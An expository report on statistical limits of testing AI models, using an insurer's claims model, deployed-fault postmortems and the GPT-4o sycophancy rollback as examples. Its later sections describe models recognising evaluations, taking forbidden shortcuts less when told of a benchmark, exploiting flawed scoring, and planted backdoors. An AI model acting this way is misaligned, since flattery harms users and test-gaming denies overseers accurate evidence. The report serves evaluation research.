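*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested whether five current models treat people differently because of their names. The study used 12 invented applications each for hiring, lending and emergency care, and presented each under 40 names chosen to signal race and gender. The models rated single applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked applications in groups of four. The study took 40,726 requests.

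The researchers planned 36 comparisons. If the tests were independent and each had a 5 per cent false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 84 per cent, so they used a correction that limits the expected share of findings that are false. No comparison was significant after the correction. In the yes-or-no hiring decisions, the rate for Black names was 0.2 percentage points below that for White names, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.5 below to 0.2 above.

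With only 600 requests for each race, this part of the audit could detect a gap of 0.47 percentage points with 80 per cent power. Detecting the same gap with separate groups of applicants would have taken about 177,000 in each group. Such precision from so few requests implies that the decision almost never changed with the name. However, the result covers only 12 applications, and a name can change only a close decision, so a biased model could have passed if few of the 12 were close.

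The rankings were less conclusive. When all four applications were identical except for the names, the models always ranked them equally. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties do not show that the models were avoiding racial bias in particular. When the models were asked what such a request was for, 89 per cent of their answers described a test of fairness or bias. The researchers therefore also mixed applications of different quality, which reduced that figure to 2 per cent. They found no racial gap in these rankings either, but for lending and emergency care the test could not have reliably detected a gap as large as the one an earlier study reported for charitable aid. Being listed first improved an applicant's position by 0.11 places, at least as much as any demographic effect the researchers measured.

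One of Vohra and Ravikiran's checks shows how easily a paired design can go wrong. With reworded instructions, Black names seemed to score 0.32 points lower than White ones in one analysis, but a scheduling error had put the Black names on weaker applications. Comparing the same applications shrank the gap to 0.01.

### The rule of three

With rare failures, the insurer usually has nothing to compare, because the test finds no failures at all. Suppose that the model occasionally pays a claim on a lapsed policy, with probability *p* per claim and independently each time. The probability of *n* claims without such a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, the insurer needs enough claims that a model with that rate would get through them cleanly at most 5 per cent of the time:

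(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*.

The approximation, called the rule of three, works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. To claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, the insurer needs about 3,000 clean outputs. If one of the 3,000 fails, the insurer can claim only that the rate is below about 1 in 630.

Most safety tests of language models are smaller than this. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the calculation to public sets of prompts that try to provoke harmful answers. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 times would have a 73 per cent chance of giving none on one set of 313 prompts. The largest set the paper reviews has 2,100 prompts, and a test on it that finds no harmful answers shows only that the model's failure rate is below about 1 in 700.

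The rule also has conditions that are easy to break. *Bellman Language Models* (2026), which uses it to decide when to stop collecting conversations, notes that *n* must be fixed in advance and that the count starts again when the mix of tasks changes. An insurer that restarts the count after every failure will eventually get 3,000 clean outputs in a row, even from a model that fails once in 1,000 outputs. A new version of the model also needs a new count. Sending 30 claims 100 times each is not the same as testing 3,000 different claims, because the model may fail on a type of claim that is not among the 30.

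Someone must also judge the outputs. Handlers who recheck 50 approvals a day need 60 days to check 3,000. If they miss half of the failures, finding none in 3,000 outputs supports only the conclusion that the failure rate is below 1 in 500.

### Failure rates of one in a billion

The same formula shows what it would take to prove the failure rates that engineers demand of the most critical systems. The last column uses Hoeffding's inequality, a more general bound that some proposals for certifying AI rely on:

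| Failure rate to rule out | Clean outputs, 95% confidence | Clean outputs, 99% confidence | Clean outputs by Hoeffding, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 | 23,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 2.3 million |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.6 million | 2.3 × 10^12 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 2.3 × 10^18 |

At a thousand claims a day, 4.6 billion claims would take the insurer about 12,600 years.

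Engineers debated this about ordinary software long before they debated it about AI. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, a single unit would run for ten billion hours, or about 1.14 million years, before failing. With ten thousand units running at once, the first failure would still take about 114 years on average.

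They then examined two ways around this. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. They applied this to test data from six programs, assuming that the trend continued. In the first program, the failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs after the first fix to less than 0.1 per cent after the sixth. Reaching the target would take 23 fixes, and finding the last bug alone would take 340,000 years. The other programs would need between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

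The other way is to run several separately written versions and let them vote. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two given versions fail together about once in ten billion hours. But if they actually fail together once in ten million hours, engineers could test for 100 years and most likely never see it happen. They would then conclude that the failures were independent and overrate the system's reliability by a factor of several hundred. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli cite, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence predicts. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which applies the arithmetic of clean runs to AI agents, reports that if failures may depend on each other in any way, a system that fails only when all its components fail gains nothing from testing them separately.

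One exception that matters for AI is a system that receives inputs slowly but can be tested quickly. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli calculate a test time of only 1.3 years for the same target. Many language models are like this. For example, a claims model that makes a thousand decisions a day could make millions in a test. The hard part is then checking whether those decisions were right.

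Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached the same conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which combine test results with the engineer's prior beliefs. After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failure, an engineer can claim it has an even chance of running for another million only if they believed almost that much before the test. A good record in earlier projects gives limited support for such a belief. If a development method has produced ten acceptable systems out of ten, and the engineer started with no opinion about it, there is still a 1 in 12 chance (about 8 per cent) that the next system will be unacceptable.

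They did not regard the target as absurd. At one failure in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most critical software but recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. For less demanding targets, Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they merely follow a standard.

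### A proposal to certify AI by sampling

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, April 2026) proposes applying the aviation target to AI. A public authority would set the acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions it covers. The developer would then show that the system stays below that rate, using statistical tools that need no access to the system's internals. The paper's example is a network that recognises pedestrians for automatic emergency braking, with a limit of one failure in a billion hours.

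The tools work as follows:

1. For each test image, the developer makes many slightly altered copies, for example with glare or scratches, and records the network's highest confidence in a wrong answer for each copy.
2. If these confidences follow a normal distribution, the bell curve, or can be transformed to fit one, the developer uses the curve to calculate how often a wrong answer would win.
3. The developer averages these probabilities over all the test images and uses Hoeffding's inequality to allow for sampling error.

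Hoeffding's inequality states that the average of *n* independent results between 0 and 1 falls short of the true average by *t* or more with a probability of at most e^(−2*nt*²). With 99 per cent confidence, the true average is therefore less than √(4.6/(2*n*)) above the measured one. For 10,000 images, this margin is 1.5 percentage points. Even if the calculated failure probability were zero for every image, the developer could certify only a failure rate below 1.5 per cent, which is about 15 million times the target of 10^−9. Reducing the margin to 10^−9 would take 2.3 × 10^18 images, or about 73,000 years of testing at a million images a second.

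Levy and Perl write that a developer can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the sample size for this target in advance, but they do not do the calculation. They acknowledge that the bound is very conservative. A bound designed for rare failures would reduce the number to 4.6 billion independent trials. But the limit is per hour, not per image. If the camera takes ten images a second and every wrong answer counts as a failure, the permitted rate is about 3 failures in 10^14 images, and the developer needs about 1.7 × 10^14 images without a wrong answer.

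The bell curve doesn't solve the problem. A probability of one in a billion corresponds to a point six standard deviations above the average, while a sample of 10,000 altered copies usually contains none beyond four. Testing whether the data fit the curve therefore gives little evidence about whether it holds at six. The paper cites checks in which the estimates came within 1 per cent of the exact values for small networks, and within 0.17 percentage points for a language model. That is good accuracy for ordinary failure rates, but 0.17 points is 1.7 million times the one-in-a-billion target.

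The braking example gives no measured failure rate, sample size or bound, so it does not show that any network could pass. Requiring an authority to state an acceptable failure rate in advance is still useful. If the limit were 1 in 1,000, a developer using a bound suited to rare failures could test for it with about 4,600 trials without a failure.

### Estimating rare failures from smaller samples

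One way to estimate a rare failure rate without waiting for failures to occur naturally is importance sampling, in which the tester draws answers from an altered model that fails more often and gives each failure less weight. If a particular bad answer has a probability of one in a million in the real model and one in ten in the altered one, each occurrence counts as only 1/100,000 of a failure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that the main risk is an erratic or collapsed estimate, which happens if the altered model seldom produces some kinds of failure that the real one produces. The paper also estimates the failure probability for one fixed prompt at a time, so somebody still has to choose the right prompts.

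The tester can instead search for inputs that trigger bad outputs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which covers probabilities between 10^−5 and 10^−9, warns that for the rarest outputs such a search often finds none, so the estimate is zero and looks like a perfect result.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does not need an altered model. It pauses the original model partway through writing several answers and shifts the effort towards those that seem to be heading for a failure. If it copies an unfinished answer five times, each copy counts for a fifth as much as the original would have. The paper reports more efficient and reliable estimates than with ordinary sampling. However, the method uses the model's internal signals to pick these answers, so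 an insurer that rents its model cannot use it.

A method that can work with logprobs comes from Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, most of whom work at Anthropic. Instead of noting only whether a query led to a bad output, they measure how probable the bad output was. The insurer could take 1,000 claims that the model should refer, and read the probability of "approve" for each. The method then looks at how the highest probabilities grow with the number of queries:

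1. Calculate the score −ln(−ln *p*) for each query, where *p* is the probability of the bad output.
2. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
3. Fit a straight line and extend it to smaller shares, such as the top 1 in 100,000.

In effect, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the exponent of the highest probability by the same factor. If the worst query in 100 has a probability of 10^−6 and the worst in 1,000 has 10^−4, that factor is two-thirds. The forecast for the worst in 10,000 is then 10^−2.67, or about 1 in 460, and for the worst in 100,000 it is about 1 in 60.

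Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances, using up to 90,000 queries to represent real use. Their forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. Some misses were much larger, so the average error was a factor of about 50. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. About a third of all forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error. A simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries gave forecasts that were too low 72 per cent of the time.

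For most of these tests, the researchers calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence, although a model can give the same instructions in many other words. When they counted any answer that contained a key term, they had to draw at least 100 answers per query, which removes much of the saving. The fitted line also depends on only ten queries, and they checked it over increases of up to about a thousandfold. An insurer that starts with 1,000 claims would have to extrapolate a millionfold to reach one in a billion, which is a thousand times further than the researchers checked.

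The method also assumes that queries in deployment come from the same distribution as the test queries. Fraudsters who learn which invoices the model accepts will send more of them, and the forecast will then be too low.

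## Failures in deployed models that the tests missed

Anthropic and OpenAI have published detailed accounts of faults that their own tests missed and that reached users. These accounts do not cover most of the methods described above, so the judgements here about which method would have caught each fault are this report's own analysis.

### Three faults in Anthropic's servers

In August and September 2025, many users of Anthropic's Claude models got worse answers than usual. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the decline to three overlapping faults in the servers and software that run the models.

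On 5 August, some requests to Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model began going to servers configured for prompts of up to a million tokens, where short prompts got worse answers. This affected 0.8 per cent of requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic sent many more short prompts to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 per cent of requests were affected. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first, so some users got bad answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in this period had at least one misrouted message. Among customers who reached Sonnet 4 through Google's cloud, fewer than 0.0004 per cent of requests were misrouted.

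On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured its servers that use TPUs, Google's AI processors. The servers then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit. The answer to a question in English might have a Thai greeting in the middle, and code might contain obvious syntax errors. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The remaining fault came from a compiler, which translates a program into instructions for the processor. To choose the next token, a server finds the most probable ones and draws from among them. In December 2024, Anthropic discovered that its TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature 0, and engineers added a workaround. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit ones, so they could produce different results for which token was most probable. In late August 2025, engineers corrected this precision problem and removed the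 workaround, which had been hiding another bug. A fast, approximate method of finding the top tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. If a claims model gave "approve" a probability of 99 per cent and the server dropped that token, the answer would be "refer".

The bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic confirmed it on Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change for that model on 4 September. It reversed the change for Opus 3 on 12 September after users reported similar problems. It never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there too as a precaution.

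### Why the evaluations passed

Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, has engineers try out the model, and releases changes to a small group first. It concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. It also found that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, which helps explain why the scores barely moved. A model can write one wrong token, correct itself, and still get the final answer right, but a user reading the text would notice something odd.

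The routing error was hard to detect with small test samples. Suppose Sonnet 4 answered 98 per cent of test questions correctly on the proper servers and 90 per cent on the wrong ones. With 0.8 per cent of requests misrouted, the overall score would fall by only 0.064 percentage points. Detecting that drop with 80 per cent power would take about 760,000 answers from before the fault began and as many from after. With 16 per cent misrouted, the score would fall by 1.3 points, and 2,500 answers from each period would be enough.

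The insurer's nightly test of forty old claims would probably have missed the error as well. With 0.8 per cent of requests going to a wrong server, the test had only a 27 per cent chance of sending even one claim to such a server, which would usually still have decided the claim correctly. Logprob tracking, on an interface that returns logprobs, would have averaged the rare odd reading with many normal ones. A search for single outliers would have had a better chance of catching the error. Hourly probes from 5 to 29 August, while the share was still 0.8 per cent, would have reached a wrong server about five times on average. But nobody outside Anthropic knows whether a very short prompt would have produced visibly different logprobs on those servers.

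The corrupted text was much easier to detect. A simple rule can flag any English answer that contains Thai or Chinese characters, and an e-process can combine the flags. If the insurer tolerates one such answer in 100,000 and fears one in 1,000, each flag multiplies the evidence by 100. Two flags among the first 2,300 answers are enough to pass an alarm limit of 1,000. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its release process.

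Logprobs would help catch the dropped token only if the tester also looked at the text, because the model's probabilities could be right while the server chose the wrong token. At temperature 0, the returned token must be the one with the highest logprob, apart from near-ties, and a tester can check this in every response without a reference. The probes would have to run at busy and quiet times, because the bug depended on batch size.

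Anthropic's privacy rules also slowed the search. Engineers had limited access to users' conversations, particularly those not submitted as feedback, so they often could not see the answers people were complaining about. Fixing one fault did not end the complaints. In an early notice quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, Anthropic attributed a 56.5-hour decline in Opus 4.1's quality between 25 and 28 August to new serving software, which it had by then rolled back for that model. Sonnet 4 kept producing corrupted text until September. Anthropic announced on 9 September in *Model output quality* (2025), a series of status notices, that it had resolved two bugs, and added three days later that one of them had also affected Opus 3.

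Anthropic plans to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers. These evaluations can catch routing errors that a test on a separate copy of the model would miss, because that test does not pass through the faulty routing.

### The wrong model under the right name

A comparable fault occurred at OpenAI in August 2026, when some subscribers who selected GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT got answers from GPT-5.5-mini. One of them discovered this in the browser's network log, which listed both the requested model and the one that had answered, and described it in the OpenAI forum thread *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*. A user in another thread, *Possible GPT-5.6 Sol routing mismatch*, logged such a request on 23 August and found the routing back to normal on the afternoon of the 26th.

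According to a user's post in *Why is GPT-5.6 failing long-context tasks?*, OpenAI acknowledged and fixed a fault that had moved about 3 per cent of turns in its Pro and Thinking modes to the smaller model. This evidence is weaker than Anthropic's postmortem because it comes from users, who could not see what OpenAI's monitoring had found. Some downgrades may have been deliberate. The reply that closed *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded* said that account activity can temporarily limit access to a model, but gave no details of the checks.

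Comparing the two model names in every response would probably have caught this fault immediately. But the comparison relies on the provider's own labels, and one user reported that the label beside the answers still showed GPT-5.6. The label resembles the carry flag on AMD's processors, which indicated success when the random number was bad.

Hard problems with known answers and measurements of response time both test a model without relying on its label. One subscriber noticed that the supposed reasoning model answered a complex astrophysics question instantly, with many errors. A 3 per cent share would hardly change the average score across all customers. However, the forum posts suggest that affected accounts got the wrong model repeatedly, so one of these customers could have found the fault by testing the model for one night.

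### Three changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) attributes this to three changes in the product around the model. None of them affected the API, through which other companies' software reaches Claude, so even a very sensitive test would have missed the problem if it was run only through the API. To catch such problems, tests have to reach the model through the same software as the real work.

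On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Internal tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter delays for most tasks, and Anthropic judged the loss acceptable. Users disagreed. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most users stayed on the default, and the company reversed the change on 7 April. A statistical test on response times would almost certainly have raised an alarm on the first day, but it could not have shown whether the faster answers were worth the lower intelligence.

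On 26 March, Anthropic changed its program to make it cheaper to resume a session after a break of more than an hour. The program was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when the user came back, but a bug made it do so at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it repeated itself and used tools strangely. The deletions also prevented the program from reusing stored prompts, and Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

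The code had passed human and automated reviews, tests of individual parts and of the whole program, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce, one of them by hiding it in most sessions. The engineers took more than a week to find the cause, and they fixed it on 10 April. When they later gave Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 the faulty code to review, along with the other code needed to understand it, only Opus 4.7 found the bug.

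Ordinary known-answer tests would have missed this bug, because they send a question and take the answer without an hour's pause. A metamorphic test could have caught it by giving the agent the same task twice, once straight through and once with a long break in the middle, and checking that the quality of the work was the same. A chart of tokens used per task might also have revealed the extra cost, even if nobody suspected the break.

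The last change, on 16 April, was an instruction to keep text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines of the instructions one at a time to see what effect each had. One evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

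Weeks of testing do not help if the tests leave out the affected tasks or include too few of them. If the share of tasks solved fell from 70 to 67 per cent, detecting the drop with separate sets of tasks would take about 3,800 tasks with the instruction and another 3,800 without it. Running the same tasks with and without the instruction would take about 870 tasks, if the result changed in a tenth of them. Measuring the length of the answers would have revealed the instruction's effect immediately, but the instruction was meant to shorten them.

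The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, erratic decline. At first, Anthropic could not reproduce the problems through its evaluations or its staff's use. The company has promised to have more staff use the public version, to run broad evaluations for every change to the instructions, and to gradually introduce any change that might reduce intelligence.

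### A model that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, then the model in ChatGPT, because it had made the model sycophantic. The model tried to please users even when it should have disagreed. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) describes a Reddit post in which a user said ChatGPT had supported a decision to stop taking a medicine.

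OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested alone. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The offline evaluations, which run on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. Users also seemed to like the update in an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group and compares the results. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the favourable numbers more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

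The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the harm. It began restoring the earlier version on Monday and finished about 24 hours later. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports 500 million weekly users, so even a fault that lasts less than a week can reach a great many people.

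The A/B test relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which the training had also rewarded. A model that learns to win approval will do well on a test that measures approval, so the test was not an independent check. A two-sample test on the texts would have detected a change in the model, which OpenAI already knew about.

A metamorphic test would probably have caught the fault. The tester could present the same business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and ask whether it is sound. If the model approves the user's own plan 5 percentage points more often, and its verdicts differ in a tenth of the pairs, just over 300 pairs give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. OpenAI could easily afford this. It had already discussed the risk of sycophancy, but its release process did not include a test for it. It has since promised to add one, and to let concerns about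 behaviour block a release even when the metrics are good.

Reducing flattery can also make other qualities worse. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model for free users, to be briefer and less flattering. Infobae reports that the new version made more factual errors than its predecessor on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the model from August. Its score on a set of mental-health conversations fell from 51.7 to 48.7. Each version's score has a standard error of about 1 point, so the drop is a little larger than chance would usually produce. In this case, the tests detected the decline, and OpenAI released the update anyway.

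### User reports as a detector

Users were central to revealing most of these faults. They can notice things that no evaluation measures, and they far outnumber the test questions. But they also complain when nothing is wrong.

Suppose a provider answers a million requests a day and normally gets 100 complaints. If one bad answer in 1,000 leads to a complaint, a fault that affects 0.8 per cent of requests adds eight complaints a day, within the usual daily variation of about ten, while a fault that affects 16 per cent adds 160. This fits Anthropic's experience in 2025, when it could not distinguish the early reports from normal variation but saw a sharp rise on 29 August.

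The provider can detect the smaller increase by adding up complaints over time. A CUSUM chart designed to distinguish 108 complaints a day from 100, with its limit at 6.9, would raise an alarm after about three weeks. This assumes people complain independently, but they read each other's posts, so a rumour can set off the alarm when the model has no fault. A large customer who leaves without complaining also adds nothing to the count.

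Even a clear rise in complaints doesn't reveal the cause. When complaints rose on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's change to its traffic, because it had no good way to match reports with changes. Matching them would be easier with a dated record of every change and separate complaint counts for each model, platform and product version. Overlapping faults can still mislead engineers, because fixing one removes only some of the complaints.

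Some user complaints deserve attention even when the provider's own metrics look normal. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) describes OpenAI's investigation of complaints about its programming agent, Codex. The company had no immediate evidence of a decline from its own use or its main product metrics, but it assigned some of its best engineers to the question full time and planned a more structured feedback form. A provider that responds slowly can lose its customers' trust. During the Claude Code problems, Fortune (2026) reported that several heavy users had cancelled their subscriptions and that some felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response.

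An insurer can use reports from its claims handlers in the same way. Handlers will notice foreign characters or a confused explanation on a referred claim, and claimants will complain about delays, but wrong approvals will rarely be reported. To help handlers report the faults they do see, the insurer can add a button to their screens that saves the claim, the answer, the model's name and the time. A supplier can do little with a complaint that the answers have got worse, but Anthropic said that specific, reproducible examples from users helped it find the Claude Code faults.

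## Defects that tests on outputs cannot reveal

Better tests could have caught most of the faults at Anthropic and OpenAI. Even careful testing can miss other defects. The tests may include almost none of the inputs that trigger the defect, the component may behave differently when it detects a test, or somebody may have used cryptography to hide the defect.

### Triggers that are rare in testing and common in use

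Suppose the insurer is about to introduce a new claim form. The model decides every claim on that form wrongly and every other claim correctly. One in 100,000 old claims uses the form because of a small trial, and half of all claims will use it next year. The insurer tests the model on 10,000 old claims drawn at random and finds no errors.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how wrong such a tester can be. The tester sees only outputs and estimates the model's average loss in use, where each decision has a loss between 0 and 1. The calculation compares the defective model with a sound one that gives the same outputs on every input without the trigger. For at least one of the two, whatever method the tester uses, the expected error of the estimate is at least

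(δ*L*/4) × (1 − ε)^*m*,

where

- ε is the share of test inputs that contain the trigger, here 0.00001
- δ is the share of inputs in use that contain it, here 0.5
- *L* is the difference in average loss between inputs with and without the trigger, here 1
- *m* is the number of tests, here 10,000.

The result is 0.125 × 0.905, or about 0.11, so the estimated error rate can be off by at least 11 percentage points on average.

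The factor (1 − ε)^*m* is the probability that no test contains the trigger, here 90 per cent. In that case both models produce the same outputs, although one will get half of next year's claims wrong and the other none. The tester therefore has to give the same estimate for both, and the safest estimate is about halfway between 0 and 50 per cent. That estimate will be wrong by about 24 points whichever model the tester has, so the true minimum error here is roughly twice the bound.

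The insurer would need about 300,000 random old claims, by the rule of three, to have a 95 per cent chance of including the form at least once. But an insurer that thinks of the new form can write a few claims on it. For testers who choose their own inputs, Srivastava proves a much weaker bound, (ε*L*/4) × (1 − *m*ε), which is about 2 in a million with the same numbers.

The bound is so small because the proof requires triggers to be scattered at random over all possible inputs, so that no choice of test inputs is better than any other. Triggers scattered this way are as rare in use as in testing and do little harm on average. The theorem therefore shows that a clever search may miss a trigger that follows no pattern, but not that it could miss a common, harmful failure.

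Srivastava states that these worst cases do not imply that typical models behave this way. The paper is a single-author preprint with visible errors. Its bound for random tests follows from a standard argument that is easy to check. But in an extension to defects that only partly show in the outputs, one formula gives zero in the case where Srivastava claims it matches the main result.

Once the model is in service, the insurer can sample the claims it actually receives. If handlers recheck ten random live decisions next year, the chance that none of them involves the new form is about 1 in 1,000. But these checks find the defect only after the harm has begun. A model that decides a thousand claims a day will have got about 500 wrong by the first evening. The insurer can reduce the harm by giving the model only a small share of the claims at first. If the trigger is also rare in use, say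 one claim in 10,000, live checks may take years to find it. A defect that rare matters mainly if each failure is expensive.

### Components that recognise a test

In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing a defeat device in its diesel cars, software that detected official emissions tests. Laboratories ran these tests on rollers, following a fixed schedule of speeds and barely turning the steering wheel. The software monitored signals such as steering, speed and air pressure, and turned the emission controls fully on when the signals matched a test. In ordinary driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide contained the software.

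Any number of further tests on the rollers would have given the same good results. Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess emissions by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board.

A language model can learn to distinguish tests from real work without anyone programming it to, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use with an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people and 0.5 for guessing. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found the ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

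Developers now measure evaluation awareness in their system cards, their published accounts of a model's safety tests. In the June 2026 card for Mythos 5, Anthropic reported significant rates of it and noted that the model does not always put it into words. In the card for Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model mentions significantly more often than earlier models did that it is being tested. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

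*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43 per cent of transcripts from an automated audit of Mythos 5.2, internal readings connected the model's awareness of a test to a specific choice it made. The share was 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. An investigator with access to the model's internals reviews each transcript, a second model scores it from 1 to 10, and transcripts that score 6 or more are counted. cheema objects that the model's card gives little or no indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

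A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change its behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a task designed to tempt models into taking a forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the instructions began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely changed the share for Fable 5.1, which fell from 57 to 53 per cent. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with stricter safeguards.

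This resembles the defeat device, although nothing suggests that anyone intended it. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. The comparison covers one task in which the model was told about the test. Still, Fable 5.2 took shortcuts in only about 10 per cent of runs across peralice's whole benchmark, against 30 per cent for Opus 5.5, yet it exploited a flawed scoring system in an ordinary programming task. The low benchmark score may therefore partly reflect how well the model recognises traps.

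OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models behaved in a safety test of whether programming agents respect warnings and in similar real work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models' written reasoning mentioned a test in 57 to 84 per cent of test runs, but also in 5 to 24 per cent of real ones.

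The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to explain much of the gap. When a model's reasoning correctly identified the purpose as respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time. When it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, it succeeded 22.8 per cent of the time, perhaps because a warning can look like such an instruction. When Hsu and Arnesen changed the instructions, merely telling the agent about the evaluation had no significant effect, but naming the right purpose substantially raised the success rate and naming the wrong one substantially lowered it. The study covered only six models, and its tests matched real cases only approximately. Even so, a tester cannot assume that a model which recognises a test will always look safer than it is.

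Researchers with access to a model's internals can suppress the signals associated with awareness of a test and see how its behaviour changes. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, reports that when Anthropic did this to Opus 4.6, the model cooperated somewhat more often with harmful instructions. The model may therefore behave worse in real use than in tests. But its suspicion of a test may also help it recognise misuse, in which case suppressing the suspicion disables a safeguard that would work in real use too. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic found that evaluation awareness and reasoning about grading appeared to have only modest effects on behaviour.

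Testing under real conditions worked on Volkswagen. The insurer can come close to this because its model sees only the request. If the insurer resends a real claim unchanged, almost nothing marks it as a test, except perhaps an old date. Handlers can also recheck live decisions, which requires no separate test. Agents are harder to test because they use tools, and the tester usually has to simulate what the tools return. Infobae reports that OpenAI warns that models detect inconsistencies in these simulated responses even when the conversation is real, and that each generation is better at it.

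### Defects hidden with cryptography

A malicious supplier could also build in a backdoor, a hidden defect that only it knows how to trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that buys a classifier for loan applications. The supplier secretly sells applicants advice on how to change a few details, such as the last digits of the loan amount, so that the classifier always approves the loan.

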